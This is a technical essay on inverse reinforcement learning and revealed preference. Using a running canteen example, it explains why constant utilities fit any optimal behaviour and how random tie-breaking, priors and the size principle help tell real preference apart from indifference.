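# Assuming that people choose optimally when inferring their utility: random tie-breaking, bounded rationality and the alternatives

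## How a person's wants are inferred from their actions

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what someone wants from what they do. An observer records a person's actions and searches for a utility function, a numerical measure of how much the person values each outcome, that would explain those actions. Economists study a closely related problem called revealed preference. People solve a version of the IRL problem whenever they guess why a stranger has started to run. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) modelled this everyday skill as planning in reverse. In their model, onlookers expect other people to plan more or less rationally towards their goals, and reason back from an action to the goal that would have produced it.

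Engineers want to infer objectives from behaviour because a good objective is hard to write down. For example, nobody has a formula for a well-scrambled egg, but many people can show a robot how to scramble one. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps (*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Its developers used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and used the estimates to improve the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

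Researchers in AI safety have a more demanding goal. They would like a capable AI system to learn the wants of its human principal, the person it is meant to serve, and then act on them. Steinhardt and Evans stress that this is hard because nobody observes those wants directly. The system has to infer them from the person's actions, using some assumption about how wants lead to actions. The simplest assumption is that the person always takes the best action available and picks at random when several are equally good.

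### Ten lunches

A canteen offers four meals, A, B, C and D. An observer watches one person there for ten days, and the person takes A every day.

A utility function for this person assigns each meal a number, say 10 for A, 7 for B, 4 for C and 1 for D. An action is taking one meal. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, such as "always take A" or "toss a coin between A and B". An action is optimal if its expected long-run utility is at least as high as that of every other available action. Expected utility is an average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. If the cook burns A one day in five and a burnt A is worth 0, A's expected utility is 8, which is still higher than B's. Actions can also tie. Someone who values A and B equally, and above the rest, has two optimal actions, and any mixture of the two is an optimal policy.

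"Long-run" matters once today's choice affects tomorrow. Researchers represent such problems as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state $s$, the person takes an action $a$, and a transition function gives the probability of each possible next state $s'$. The step yields a reward $R(s,a,s')$; a utility function that scores single steps in this way goes by the name of reward function. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards the further off they lie. The optimal value of an action, written $Q^*(s,a)$, is the total discounted reward the person can expect after taking $a$ in state $s$ and choosing optimally from then on:

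$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

An action is optimal in a state if no other action there has a higher $Q^*$.

Suppose A is so rich that it gives a reward of 10 on a hungry day but leaves the person queasy the next day, when no meal gives any pleasure. The appetite then returns. B gives 7 and has no after-effects. With $\gamma = 0.9$, eating B every day is worth $7 + 0.9 \cdot 7 + 0.81 \cdot 7 + \dots = 70$, while eating A today and B afterwards is worth $10 + 0 + 0.81 \cdot 70 = 66.7$. So the person eats B every day, despite liking the taste of A better. If the discount factor were below 3/7, A would be optimal. An observer who saw only that the person always ate B, and didn't account for the queasiness, would conclude that B tastes best.

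The ten lunches in the main example have no after-effects, and the menu stays the same whatever the person eats. Future utility therefore adds the same amount to every $Q^*$, so the optimal action is to choose the meal with the highest utility.

### Bayes' rule and the behavioural model

The observer has to run all this backwards, from actions to utilities. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) cast the task as Bayesian inference. The observer begins with a prior, which assigns each candidate utility function a probability before any lunch has taken place, and ends with a posterior, the probabilities after taking the lunches into account. If each choice depends only on the current state and the utility function, Bayes' rule gives

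$$P(R \mid \text{actions}) \;\propto\; P(R) \prod_{t} P(a_t \mid s_t, R)$$

The posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. The likelihood is the product on the right, which gives the probability of these actions if $R$ were what the person wanted. Observing the canteen isn't enough to determine this probability. Calculating it requires a behavioural model, which is a rule that states how likely each action is, given a utility function.

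A numerical example shows how much depends on this. Suppose the observer is sure that the person has a single favourite among the four meals, and gives each meal a prior probability of 1/4 of being that favourite. On the first day the person takes A.

If the observer assumes that people always choose their favourite, the first lunch shows that the favourite is A. If the observer assumes that they choose it seven times in ten, and each of the other meals one time in ten, the posterior probability that A is the favourite is $0.7/(0.7+0.1+0.1+0.1) = 0.7$ after one day and 0.94 after two, and by the tenth day the odds on A are about 94 million to one. If the observer assumes that the person chooses uniformly at random, A has a likelihood of 1/4 whatever the favourite is, so the posterior stays equal to the prior however many lunches are observed. An observer who assumes that the person always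 avoids the favourite rules out A on the first day.

The lunches are identical in all these cases, and without a behavioural model there is no likelihood from which to infer anything. (The restriction to a single favourite matters too, since a utility function that rates all four meals equally also makes A an optimal choice every day.) Methods that don't use probabilities also need a behavioural model. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, searched directly for reward functions under which the observed policy is optimal, so their behavioural model is the assumption of optimality.

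Most IRL algorithms use one of three models of how people choose. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) calls these models standard. Under optimal choice, the person takes only optimal actions. Under noisy choice, also called Boltzmann choice, every action is possible but better ones are exponentially more likely. Under causal-entropy choice, the person maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping each decision random, which favours plans that still work after a mistake, such as taking a direct train over a slightly faster route with tight connections.

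### Copying a person and knowing what the person wants

How much a wrong utility function matters depends on what the observer uses it for. Often the purpose is imitation learning, in which a machine learns a person's policy so that it can act as the person does. This may not involve inferring a utility function, but when it does, Skalse and Abate note that the function need not match the person's real preferences as long as it helps the machine imitate the person.

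*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that a learner can perform as well as an expert without working out which reward the expert was maximising. The paper assumed that this reward is a weighted sum of known features, which for a driver might include speed and distance from other cars. A learner that matches the expert's expected total for each feature earns the same expected reward, whatever the weights are.

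For the same reason, good prediction is weak evidence that an inferred utility is correct. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on the hundredth. A model in which this person enjoys boring tasks would predict their actions correctly 99 per cent of the time, but it would be a very bad guide to what to give them next.

An assistant that orders a person's lunch at the same canteen could copy their past choices and order A. But if the canteen closes and the only place left serves four dishes the person has never tried, there is no past behaviour to copy, and the assistant needs to know what the person liked about A. Economists face the same difficulty with policies that have no precedent. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which had taxed new cars at some of the world's highest rates for so long that past data gave little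 indication of how Danes would behave under lower ones. Economists estimated what car owners wanted and used those estimates to calculate that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

Copying also cannot outperform the person being copied, as Shah observes in *What is ambitious value learning?*, whereas the hope for a very capable assistant is that it will do better for people than they could do for themselves. If the person in the canteen takes A out of habit and would enjoy C more, a copy will keep ordering A. To do better, the assistant has to distinguish the person's wants from their mistakes, which depends heavily on the behavioural model.

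Even with a correct behavioural model, the inferred wants may be wrong in new situations. Suppose that A comes from a counter next to the only quiet tables. "Likes the taste of A" and "likes a quiet table" then fit the ten lunches equally well, and more lunches in the same canteen would not show which is right. An assistant with either belief would order well there, but if the quiet tables were moved next to B, the two beliefs would call for different orders. Skalse and Abate proved a general result of this kind. If the person follows one of the three standard models, the reward function that IRL recovers is good enough to find optimal behaviour in the environment where the learning took place (for optimal choice, this requires that the person's policy reveal every tied option). If the transition function differs in even a single state, this is no longer guaranteed, and reward functions that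 explain the old behaviour equally well can be as far apart as Skalse and Abate's measure of distance allows.

Watching a person in more than one task might reveal more about what they want. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) studied a machine that acts for a person in a series of tasks. Each time the machine surprises the person by acting worse than they would have, the person demonstrates the right behaviour. The machine tries to surprise the person as rarely as possible.

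### From watching to a shared game

The machine-learning form of the problem goes back to Russell's *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). Russell's interest was partly scientific, in modelling how humans and animals behave, and partly practical. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018), Russell thought that a reward function carries over to a changed environment better than a policy does. Given Skalse and Abate's theorem, we can reasonably hope for this but not assume it. In 2000, Ng and Russell stated the problem formally and gave the first algorithms for it. They assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal, and they already saw that a large set of reward functions would usually fit it.

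In this early work, the machine only observes the person. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models them as two players in a game, a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward at every step, and that reward depends on a parameter $\theta$ that describes what the human wants. The human knows $\theta$. The robot starts with only a prior over $\theta$, which the human also knows, and both see the state of the world and each other's actions. Because they share a reward, the robot has a reason to learn $\theta$ and the human has a reason to teach it. The game also avoids a problem with plain IRL, in which a robot that watches people in the morning might infer a desire for coffee and adopt it as its own. In the game, the robot's goal is for the human to have coffee.

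One of their examples shows why the change matters for the assumption of optimal choice. A person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple $1-\theta$. If $\theta = 0.49$, the person slightly prefers staples and, acting alone, would make two of them. A robot that starts with all values of $\theta$ from 0 to 1 equally likely, and treats the two staples as an optimal choice, can conclude only that $\theta$ is below one half. Its average estimate is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to the person. If the person had instead made one of each, giving up 0.02, a robot that expected to be taught could have inferred that $\theta$ was close to one half and made 50 of each, worth 50.

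A person with flawless judgement may still take an action that would be suboptimal if no robot were present. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that classical inverse reinforcement learning is the robot's best response to a person who acts as if alone, but that this pair of strategies is not, in general, the best the two can do together. Their solution still assumes that the person chooses without error, although real people make mistakes.

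## Why a constant utility fits any optimal behaviour

Even a person who never makes a mistake leaves the observer with a problem. Suppose the observer in the canteen knows for certain that the person always takes an optimal action. The first lunch of A then establishes three inequalities:

$$U(A) \ge U(B), \qquad U(A) \ge U(C), \qquad U(A) \ge U(D)$$

The other nine lunches give the same three conditions. Utilities of 10, 7, 4 and 1 satisfy them, but so do utilities of 5, 5, 5 and 5, because each condition only requires one utility to be at least as high as another. This constant (or flat) utility would also fit if the person had taken D every day or switched meals at random. It makes every action optimal, so no record of optimal actions can rule it out.

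An algorithm that looks only for some utility function under which the ten lunches are optimal could return a constant one, even though few people who watched the lunches would conclude that the person doesn't care what they eat. An assistant that acted on this function would have no reason to order A rather than D.

### Ng and Russell's condition

Looking further ahead doesn't help. Take the earlier case in which A leaves the person queasy the next day, the discount factor is 0.9 and the person always eats B. Let $r_A$ and $r_B$ be the rewards of the two meals on a hungry day and $r_Q$ the reward of a queasy day. Eating B every day must be at least as good as eating A once and then returning to B. The two plans are the same from the third day on, so only the first two days matter:

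$$r_B + 0.9\,r_B \;\ge\; r_A + 0.9\,r_Q$$

The rewards in that example (7 for B, 10 for A and 0 for a queasy day) satisfy this, because 13.3 is more than 10. If all three rewards are some number $c$, both sides equal $1.9c$.

Ng and Russell found the general condition for a known policy $\pi$ in an environment with finitely many states, where the reward depends only on the state. Let $R$ be the list of rewards, one per state. Let $P_\pi$ be the table whose rows give the probabilities of each next state when the person follows $\pi$, and $P_a$ the same table for a person who takes action $a$. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result as follows: $\pi$ is optimal if and only if, for every action $a$ and in every state,

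$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0$$

The product $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$ is the total discounted reward the person can expect from each state by following $\pi$. Multiplying it by $P_\pi - P_a$ gives the difference between the average of this total over the next states that $\pi$ leads to and its average over those that $a$ leads to. The condition therefore requires that no single departure from $\pi$ leads to a higher average.

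Suppose the reward is $c$ in every state, where $c$ may be zero. The person collects $c$ at each step whatever they do, so every state is worth $c/(1-\gamma)$. Each row of $P_\pi$ and $P_a$ sums to 1, so averaging these equal values with either matrix gives $c/(1-\gamma)$ again. The difference between the two averages is therefore zero, which makes the left side zero and satisfies the condition. This argument assumes nothing about the policy or the environment, so it holds for all of them.

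The reward functions that pass the test make up the feasible reward set. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* calls the large size of this set degeneracy. A shortage of observations isn't the cause, since *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) points out that even perfect information about optimal behaviour doesn't identify the reward function.

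### What a change of menu can reveal

Amin and Singh distinguish constant utilities from two other sources of ambiguity, one of which is the choice of units. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, does not change any decision in any environment. Utilities of 10, 7, 4 and 1 therefore represent the same preferences as 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0.

The other source is that different wants can lead to the same action, as in the earlier case of the quiet tables. The person with utilities of 10, 7, 4 and 1 for A, B, C and D takes A every day, and so does someone with utilities of 10, 1, 4 and 7. If A ran out, the first would take B and the second D. Amin and Singh call this experimental unidentifiability, because a better experiment can remove it. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x,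 or it may also get a smaller reward from a square y on the way. Moving the walls so that x is at least eleven steps away and y at most four can show how much y is worth to the agent.

In the canteen, the observer could take A off the menu, then B, and so learn the order of the meals. To learn the distances between them, the observer could offer a choice between C and a lottery that gives A with probability $p$ and D otherwise. If the utilities of A, B, C and D are 10, 7, 4 and 1, the person takes the lottery when $p$ is above 1/3 and C when it is below. This threshold gives C's position between D and A. The observer can find it to within 0.01 in seven choices by starting at $p = 1/2$ and halving the remaining range after each answer. Amin and Singh's algorithm similarly finds the best and worst states, then compares every other state with gambles between them. Since one environment can include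 a separate choice in every state, the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision required.

Amin and Singh think it is unrealistic to assume that an observer can rearrange a person's environment at will. If the observer can choose only from a limited set of environments, they propose picking the one with the largest guaranteed reduction in the feasible set at each step. They prove that this needs only slightly more experiments than the best possible plan.

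No experiment can rule out a constant utility, though, because an indifferent person could have made every one of those choices, lottery tickets included. Amin and Singh therefore changed the definition of success. An algorithm succeeds if it recovers the reward function, up to a choice of units, whenever the true one isn't constant. If the true one is constant, any answer is accepted. No algorithm could also guarantee the right answer for constant rewards, because an indifferent person may behave exactly like someone who loves A. Accepting any answer in that case is also fairly harmless, since an indifferent person loses nothing whichever meal arrives.

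Their result relies on rewards that depend only on the state. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) covers rewards that can also depend on the action and the next state, which leave an ambiguity that changing the environment won't remove. In the queasiness example, if the reward of A rises from 10 to 19 and that of a queasy day falls from 0 to −10, the right side of the inequality becomes 19 − 9, which is still 10. The observer can't tell a pleasant meal followed by a dull day from a wonderful meal followed by a miserable one. This kind of change, called potential shaping, adds a bonus when the person enters a state and subtracts it, adjusted for discounting, when they leave. It preserves optimal behaviour under any transition function.

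An observer who only wants to predict behaviour may not need to resolve this ambiguity. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a condition on the environments observed so far. If it holds, the observer can work out optimal behaviour in a new environment without knowing the exact reward.

### Why economists assume that more is better

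Economists met the same problem when using data on prices and purchases to test whether a shopper is maximising some utility function within a budget. A constant function fits any purchases, so *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) requires utility to rise whenever the shopper gets more of any good. A weaker requirement also works: every basket of goods must have a better one close to it.

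*Revealed Preference with a Subset of Goods* (Varian, 1988) contains an example that shows what the requirement achieves, presented here with soup and bread as the goods. On Monday soup costs 1 and bread costs 2. A shopper buys one soup and two breads for 5, although two soups and one bread would have cost 4. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys two soups and one bread for 5, although Monday's basket would have cost 4. On each day the shopper could have bought the other basket and had money left for a little extra. If more is better, each basket must be strictly better than the other, so no utility function that rises with quantity can fit both purchases. A constant utility function fits them because any affordable purchase is optimal for a shopper who doesn't care what they get.

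With this requirement, purchases can refute the claim that a shopper is maximising utility. By Afriat's theorem, only circular patterns like this one can do so, because any finite record of purchases without such a pattern fits a continuous utility function that rises with quantity.

The refutation can fail if the observer doesn't see everything the shopper bought. Suppose the shopper also bought one coffee on Monday and two on Tuesday, and that coffee cost more than 1 on Monday. Tuesday's full basket would then have been too expensive on Monday, so the contradiction disappears. Varian proved that if the observer sees neither the price nor the quantity of one good, any purchases of the others are consistent with maximisation. Purchases can contradict maximisation again if the observer can put a limit on what the shopper spent on the missing good.

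The economists' requirement does not help with the ten lunches, because choosing one meal from four involves no larger or smaller quantities. Even where it applies, the utilities that fit can differ by more than a change of units. Squaring the utilities of the four meals gives 100, 49, 16 and 1, which keeps their order and so fits the same choices when outcomes are certain. Only choices involving gambles could distinguish the squared utilities from the originals. Krishnamurthy therefore recommends estimating a whole set of utility functions and regards a single best guess as unhelpful.

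### Picking one utility function from the feasible set

An assistant usually needs a single utility function to act on. Random tie-breaking removes constant utility functions by making a stronger assumption about how people choose. Several other methods keep the same behavioural model and add either assumptions about what people want or a rule for choosing among the utility functions that fit their behaviour.

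The mildest remedy is to fix the scale, for example by giving the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1, as Amin and Singh do for utilities that aren't constant. Requiring this form rules out constant utilities, because they have no distinct best and worst outcomes. But the observer is then assuming that the person cares which meal they get, which the lunches don't establish. Fixing the scale also hides how much the person cares. Someone who values the meals at 5.01, 5, 5 and 5 is assigned 1, 0, 0 and 0, and so is someone who loves A and hates the other three equally. Both would order A, but an assistant deciding whether A is worth a half-hour queue would need to know how strongly the person prefers it.

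Fixing the scale still leaves many candidates. Ng and Russell's heuristic selects the reward function that best separates the observed action from the next best one, with a penalty on large rewards:

$$\text{maximise} \quad \sum_s \Big( \min_{a \ne \pi(s)} \big[Q^\pi(s,\pi(s)) - Q^\pi(s,a)\big] - \lambda\,|R(s)| \Big)$$

Here $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the value of taking $a$ once and following $\pi$ afterwards, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The search also needs an upper limit on rewards, because otherwise doubling every reward would double the gap. Without the penalty, and with utilities between 0 and 10, the ten lunches lead to utilities of 10 for A and 0 for everything else. The heuristic therefore also assumes that the person never chose between options of nearly equal utility. But choosing A over B every day is equally compatible with a narrow preference, and in the running example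 B is worth 7. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, consider margin maximisation justified mainly for imitation.

The penalty adds the assumption that most things don't matter to the person. By itself it would select a reward of zero everywhere, because that is the simplest reward function, so it is useful only in combination with the margin. The result then depends on the penalty's weight $\lambda$, which the observed lunches don't determine. In the canteen, giving A a utility of $u$ and the other meals 0 scores $u - \lambda u$. If $\lambda$ is below 1, the best $u$ is 10. If $\lambda$ is above 1, the best $u$ is 0, which makes the utility constant again.

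Amin and Singh tested this heuristic on simulated agents in mazes of 100 squares. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none, so the assumption that few things matter was true. Across many mazes and values of $\lambda$, even the best result from a single maze had a largest error of more than 5, half the highest reward.

Lazzati and Metelli propose averaging over the feasible set because, they argue, picking an arbitrary member is optimistic and guarding against the worst member can be too cautious. Expected reward is linear in the reward function, so the policy that is optimal for the set's average, or centroid, also has the smallest average loss across the set. In the canteen, if all utilities between 0 and 1 are equally likely beforehand, the functions that make A best have an average utility of 0.8 for A and 0.4 for each of the others. Constant utilities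 are still in the set, but they don't affect the average because they form only a line through a four-dimensional cube.

Taking an average requires weights, and the lunch choices don't determine them. Lazzati and Metelli proved that, in some environments, equal weights make certain policies more likely than others before the observer has seen anything. They changed the boundaries of the set so that every deterministic policy starts out equally likely. After a change of units, the resulting centroid assigns, in each state the person visited, 1 to the action they took and 0 to every other action.

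In the original environment, this centroid leads to behaviour that is optimal for the person, provided the person does choose optimally. In other environments, it amounts to repeating what the person did. In one simulation, the demonstrator moved a few steps right across a grid and stopped. The learner then faced a grid where each arrow moved it the opposite way, and its policy was still to replay the demonstrated actions. The demonstration fits both someone who likes pressing the right arrow and someone who wanted to reach a square on the right, but replaying it would suit only the first.

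When A has sold out, the person would much rather have B than C or D, but the margin heuristic and the centroid give all three the same utility. The observer would learn more about this preference from one day without A on the menu than from any rule for choosing among the utility functions that fit the ten lunches.

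## How random tie-breaking rules out constant utilities

A constant utility function predicts nothing until the observer assumes something about how the person chooses between equally good actions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, build such an assumption into their definition of optimal choice: the person takes all optimal actions with equal probability. If $A^*(s;R)$ is the set of actions that are optimal in state $s$ under the reward function $R$, and $|A^*(s;R)|$ is the number of actions in it, the likelihood of action $a$ is

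$$P(a \mid s, R) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{|A^*(s;R)|} & \text{if } a \in A^*(s;R) \\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Under this model, someone with one optimal action always takes it, and someone with two takes each half the time. Worse actions have probability zero, so a single mistaken choice gives the true utility function a likelihood of zero.

Under this rule, an indifferent person in the canteen picks each of the four meals with equal probability, independently each day. Over ten days they would take A 2.5 times on average, and the probability that they would eat the same meal every day is 1 in 262,144. Eating the same meal every day is therefore evidence that a person cares which meal they get, which it could never be under the assumption of optimality alone.

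### Ten lunches and a prior

If A is the only best meal, ten lunches of A have a likelihood of 1. If A ties with B, the likelihood is $(1/2)^{10}$, or 1/1,024. A three-way tie gives 1/59,049, and a constant utility gives $(1/4)^{10}$, or 1/1,048,576.

The observer needs a prior to turn these into posterior probabilities. Suppose that before the first lunch the observer considers every group of joint favourites equally likely. Four meals form 15 such groups, from A alone to all four together, so each group starts with a probability of 1/15. The first lunch of A eliminates the seven groups that don't contain it. The table shows how probability shifts among the remaining eight as the person keeps eating A.

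| Lunches of A | A alone is best | A ties with one other | A ties with two others | All four tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.067 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.067 |
| 1 | 0.267 | 0.400 | 0.267 | 0.067 |
| 3 | 0.666 | 0.250 | 0.074 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.903 | 0.085 | 0.011 | 0.0009 |
| 10 | 0.997 | 0.003 | 0.00005 | 0.000001 |

The first lunch doesn't change the probability that the person's utility is constant. The observer didn't know which meals the person liked, so expected A with probability 1/4, the same probability as if the person were indifferent. The evidence against indifference comes from the person choosing A repeatedly.

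The evidence builds up quickly enough to overcome a strong prior. Suppose an observer is 99 per cent sure that the person is indifferent and divides the remaining 1 per cent equally among the four possible single favourites. After five lunches of A, the observer thinks a preference for A is more likely than indifference. After ten, the odds are about 2,650 to 1 in favour of a preference for A.

The likelihood doesn't depend on the proportions in which the person chose A and B. If they had eaten A nine times and B once, the observer would have to conclude that B is as good as A because they chose B once, although many people would suspect a preference for A. A tie between A and B gives that record a likelihood of 1/1,024, the same as for five lunches of each.

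This argument requires the observer to give ties some prior probability. An observer who spreads each meal's utility smoothly between 0 and 10 gives exact ties a probability of zero. Random tie-breaking then changes nothing, because every utility function that puts A on top has a likelihood of 1, and the posterior after ten lunches of A is the same as after one. The assumption also matters for an algorithm that looks for a single best-fitting utility function, since it might otherwise return a constant one.

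### The size principle

Psychologists use the same arithmetic to explain how people learn a concept from a few examples. In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum showed eight people some numbers that satisfied a hidden rule and asked how likely other numbers under 100 were to satisfy it too. Given 60, 80, 10 and 30, they accepted multiples of ten and rejected nearly everything else, even though "multiples of five" and "even numbers" also fit the examples.

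In Tenenbaum's model, a hypothesis $h$ is a set of numbers, and the examples are drawn at random from the correct set. A set with $|h|$ members that contains all $n$ examples has a likelihood of $1/|h|^n$. Between 1 and 100 there are 10 multiples of ten, 20 multiples of five and 50 even numbers. Four examples that are all multiples of ten therefore favour that set over multiples of five by $2^4$, or 16 to 1, and over even numbers by $5^4$, or 625 to 1. Tenenbaum called this preference for the smallest set containing all the examples the "size principle". In the canteen, the set is the optimal meals, and a constant utility corresponds to the hypothesis "any number at all" because it makes every meal optimal.

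Tenenbaum also tried a likelihood of 1 for every hypothesis consistent with the examples and 0 for the rest, which is how an observer without a tie-breaking assumption treats utility functions. Its fit to people's judgements was $R^2 = 0.74$ (1 is a perfect fit), compared with 0.91 for the version with the size principle. It fit well after one example but did not capture how people narrowed their guesses after several. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same Bayesian model, including the size principle, in a version of the number game for people and language models.

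Young children seem to reason in a similar way about what others like. *The Child as Econometrician* describes an experiment in which Kushnir and colleagues showed three- and four-year-olds a squirrel puppet taking five red discs out of a box of toys. The children then picked, from three toys, the one they thought the puppet liked, and did this twice with different toys. On average, they picked the kind the puppet had taken 0.96 times out of 2 when the box held nothing else, 1.29 times when that kind made up half the box, and 1.67 times when it made up 18 per cent. A puppet drawing blindly from a large box would take five red discs with probability 1, 1/32 and about 1/5,300 respectively. The less likely the draws were by chance, the more readily the children inferred a preference.

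In this experiment, chance depends on how many toys of each kind are in the box. The same issue arises in the canteen. Suppose the counter holds five identical trays of A and one each of B, C and D, and the staff replace each tray when it is taken. An indifferent person who grabs a tray at random gets A five times in eight, so ten lunches of A have a probability of about 1/110 instead of 1/1,048,576. The observer therefore has to decide what counts as one action before giving each action equal probability. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) merges actions with equivalent results. In its block-building task, the person doesn't care where a structure stands or which way it faces, so all placements of the first block count as one action. Merging suits a diner who thinks in terms of meals, but it would exaggerate the evidence from one who reaches for the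 nearest tray.

### What the full set of optimal actions reveals

With enough lunches, the observer would see every meal that ties for best. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate worked out what the observer could then know. They consider only which actions the person takes in each state and ignore the probabilities, because they wouldn't normally expect the proportions in which someone mixes equally good actions to convey anything about the reward. In their sense, a tie-breaking rule selects at least one optimal action in each state, and random tie-breaking selects all of them.

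They proved that a person who follows this all-inclusive rule reveals the reward function up to changes that preserve the optimal actions. More exactly, two reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$ produce the same behaviour if and only if it is possible to assign each state a number $\psi(s)$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[R_2(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\psi(s')\right] \;\le\; \psi(s)$$

for every state and action, with equality exactly when $a$ is optimal under $R_1$. The number $\psi(s)$ is the value of state $s$ under the new rewards. These values can be anything. The optimal actions must reach them, and every other action must fall short, by however much or little. In the canteen, utilities of 10, 7, 4 and 1 could equally be 3, 2.99, −50 and 0. They could not be 5, 5, 5 and 5, because B, C and D would then reach the top value as well.

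The condition also excludes reward functions that are not constant but still make every action optimal. In the queasiness example, suppose A gives 9 on a hungry day, a queasy day gives −10 and the other meals give 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, A is worth $9 - 0.9 \cdot 10 = 0$, the same as everything else. *Quantifying the Sensitivity* notes that such functions always exist. Rescaling the rewards so that the worst is 0 and the best is 1 would not exclude this one, but random tie-breaking does, because someone with these rewards would choose among the meals at random and so would not eat B every day.

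Skalse and Abate proved that, for every other tie-breaking rule in the class, some pair of reward functions produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies. For example, a diner who settles ties alphabetically eats A every day if A is the best meal, and also if all four meals are equally good. The observer can't tell these cases apart however long the record, and an assistant that chose the constant function might serve D to someone who hates it.

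Even the all-inclusive rule can leave the ranking of the other policies open. Skalse and Abate proved that, except when there is only one state with two actions, some reward functions have exactly the same optimal actions but rank other policies differently. For example, the two diners both take A, but if it ran out, one would take B and the other D. If A, B and C tie for best, D must be last, and the whole ranking of policies follows. But if a person only ever takes A, all six orders of B, C and D remain possible, as do any ties among them.

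### Faint preferences and exact schedules

Some of the utility functions that survive would seem implausible to most people. A faint preference for A explains the ten lunches as well as a strong one, since both give a likelihood of 1. With random tie-breaking, a person who values all four meals at exactly 5 eats A a quarter of the time, but if A is better by a millionth, they eat it every day. Real choices are unlikely to be so sensitive to tiny differences in utility.

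Random tie-breaking also doesn't rule out a utility function that merely rewards whatever the person did. Suppose another diner eats A, B, B, A, B, A, A, A, B and B. If A and B tie for best, this record has a likelihood of 1/1,024. But if utility can depend on the date, a function can assign 1 to the meal the diner ate each day and 0 to everything else. Only one meal is then optimal each day, so the record has a likelihood of 1. The size principle therefore favours this function, even though it counted against constant utilities.

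Only the prior can count against the hypothesis that the person wants the exact schedule observed. Suppose an observer initially considers "this person wants some exact schedule" as likely as "A and B tie for best", and divides the first probability equally among the 1,048,576 possible ten-day schedules. After seeing the record, the observer should consider the tie 1,024 times as likely as the observed schedule. The correct conclusion then depends on an assumption about what people want, because under the behavioural model alone the exact schedule fits the record better.

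### Habit and the order of the menu

The equal probabilities are an assumption about behaviour, and if they are wrong, an observer can mistake indifference for preference. Suppose the person likes all four meals equally, happens to take A on the first day, and then has the same meal every day out of habit. Ten lunches of A then have a probability of 1/4, so they are only 4 times as likely if the person really prefers A as if they are indifferent. If the person repeats the previous day's meal nine times in ten, the ratio is about 10. An observer who assumes a fresh random choice each day would calculate a ratio of about a million.

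Laboratory studies have found such a tendency. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* describes a bias towards repeating past actions that doesn't directly depend on the rewards they brought. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* found that the more often people had chosen an option before, the more often they chose it later, whatever its reward, though reward had a larger effect. But when two options are equally good, reward favours neither, so even a weak habit could decide which one a person takes.

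The layout of a menu can have a similar influence. Dayan and Bar-Hillel (2011), in *Nudge to nobesity II*, moved dishes around a menu in a laboratory study and a real-world one. Dishes at the beginning or end of their category were up to twice as popular as the same dishes in the middle. If the canteen lists its meals from A to D and an indifferent person is twice as likely to take A or D as B or C, the probability of taking A rises from 1/4 to 1/3. The probability of ten lunches of A would still be only 1 in 59,049. However, overall popularity doesn't show how any one customer chooses. Someone who always takes the top item when they have no preference would certainly eat A for ten days, and more lunches from the same menu would not reveal that they are indifferent.

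The evidence on menu order is mixed. In *Increasing the Consumption of Environmentally Friendly Foods in a University Dining Hall*, dishes with a low carbon footprint sold better at the top of the menu than at the bottom, and sales of pork, poultry and cheese fell when those items moved to the end, but beef sales did not change. *Nudging Finnish Adults into Replacing Red Meat with Plant-Based Protein* found that the order of the main dishes in a buffet had no effect on which one people chose, though the dishes stood side by side and diners could see what came next. Position may matter most to people without a strong preference, and many of those who ordered beef may have had one. If so, position would mislead an observer mainly in the cases that random tie-breaking has to handle.

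According to Skalse and Abate, such departures matter because an observer who wrongly assumes that the person reveals every optimal action may infer a reward function with the wrong optimal actions.

An observer who controls the menu can sometimes make the assumption of random tie-breaking true. If the canteen lists the four meals in a new random order each day, an indifferent person who always takes the top item will eat each meal with probability 1/4, whatever they ate the day before. Ten lunches of A from a shuffled menu would be good evidence against a position effect.

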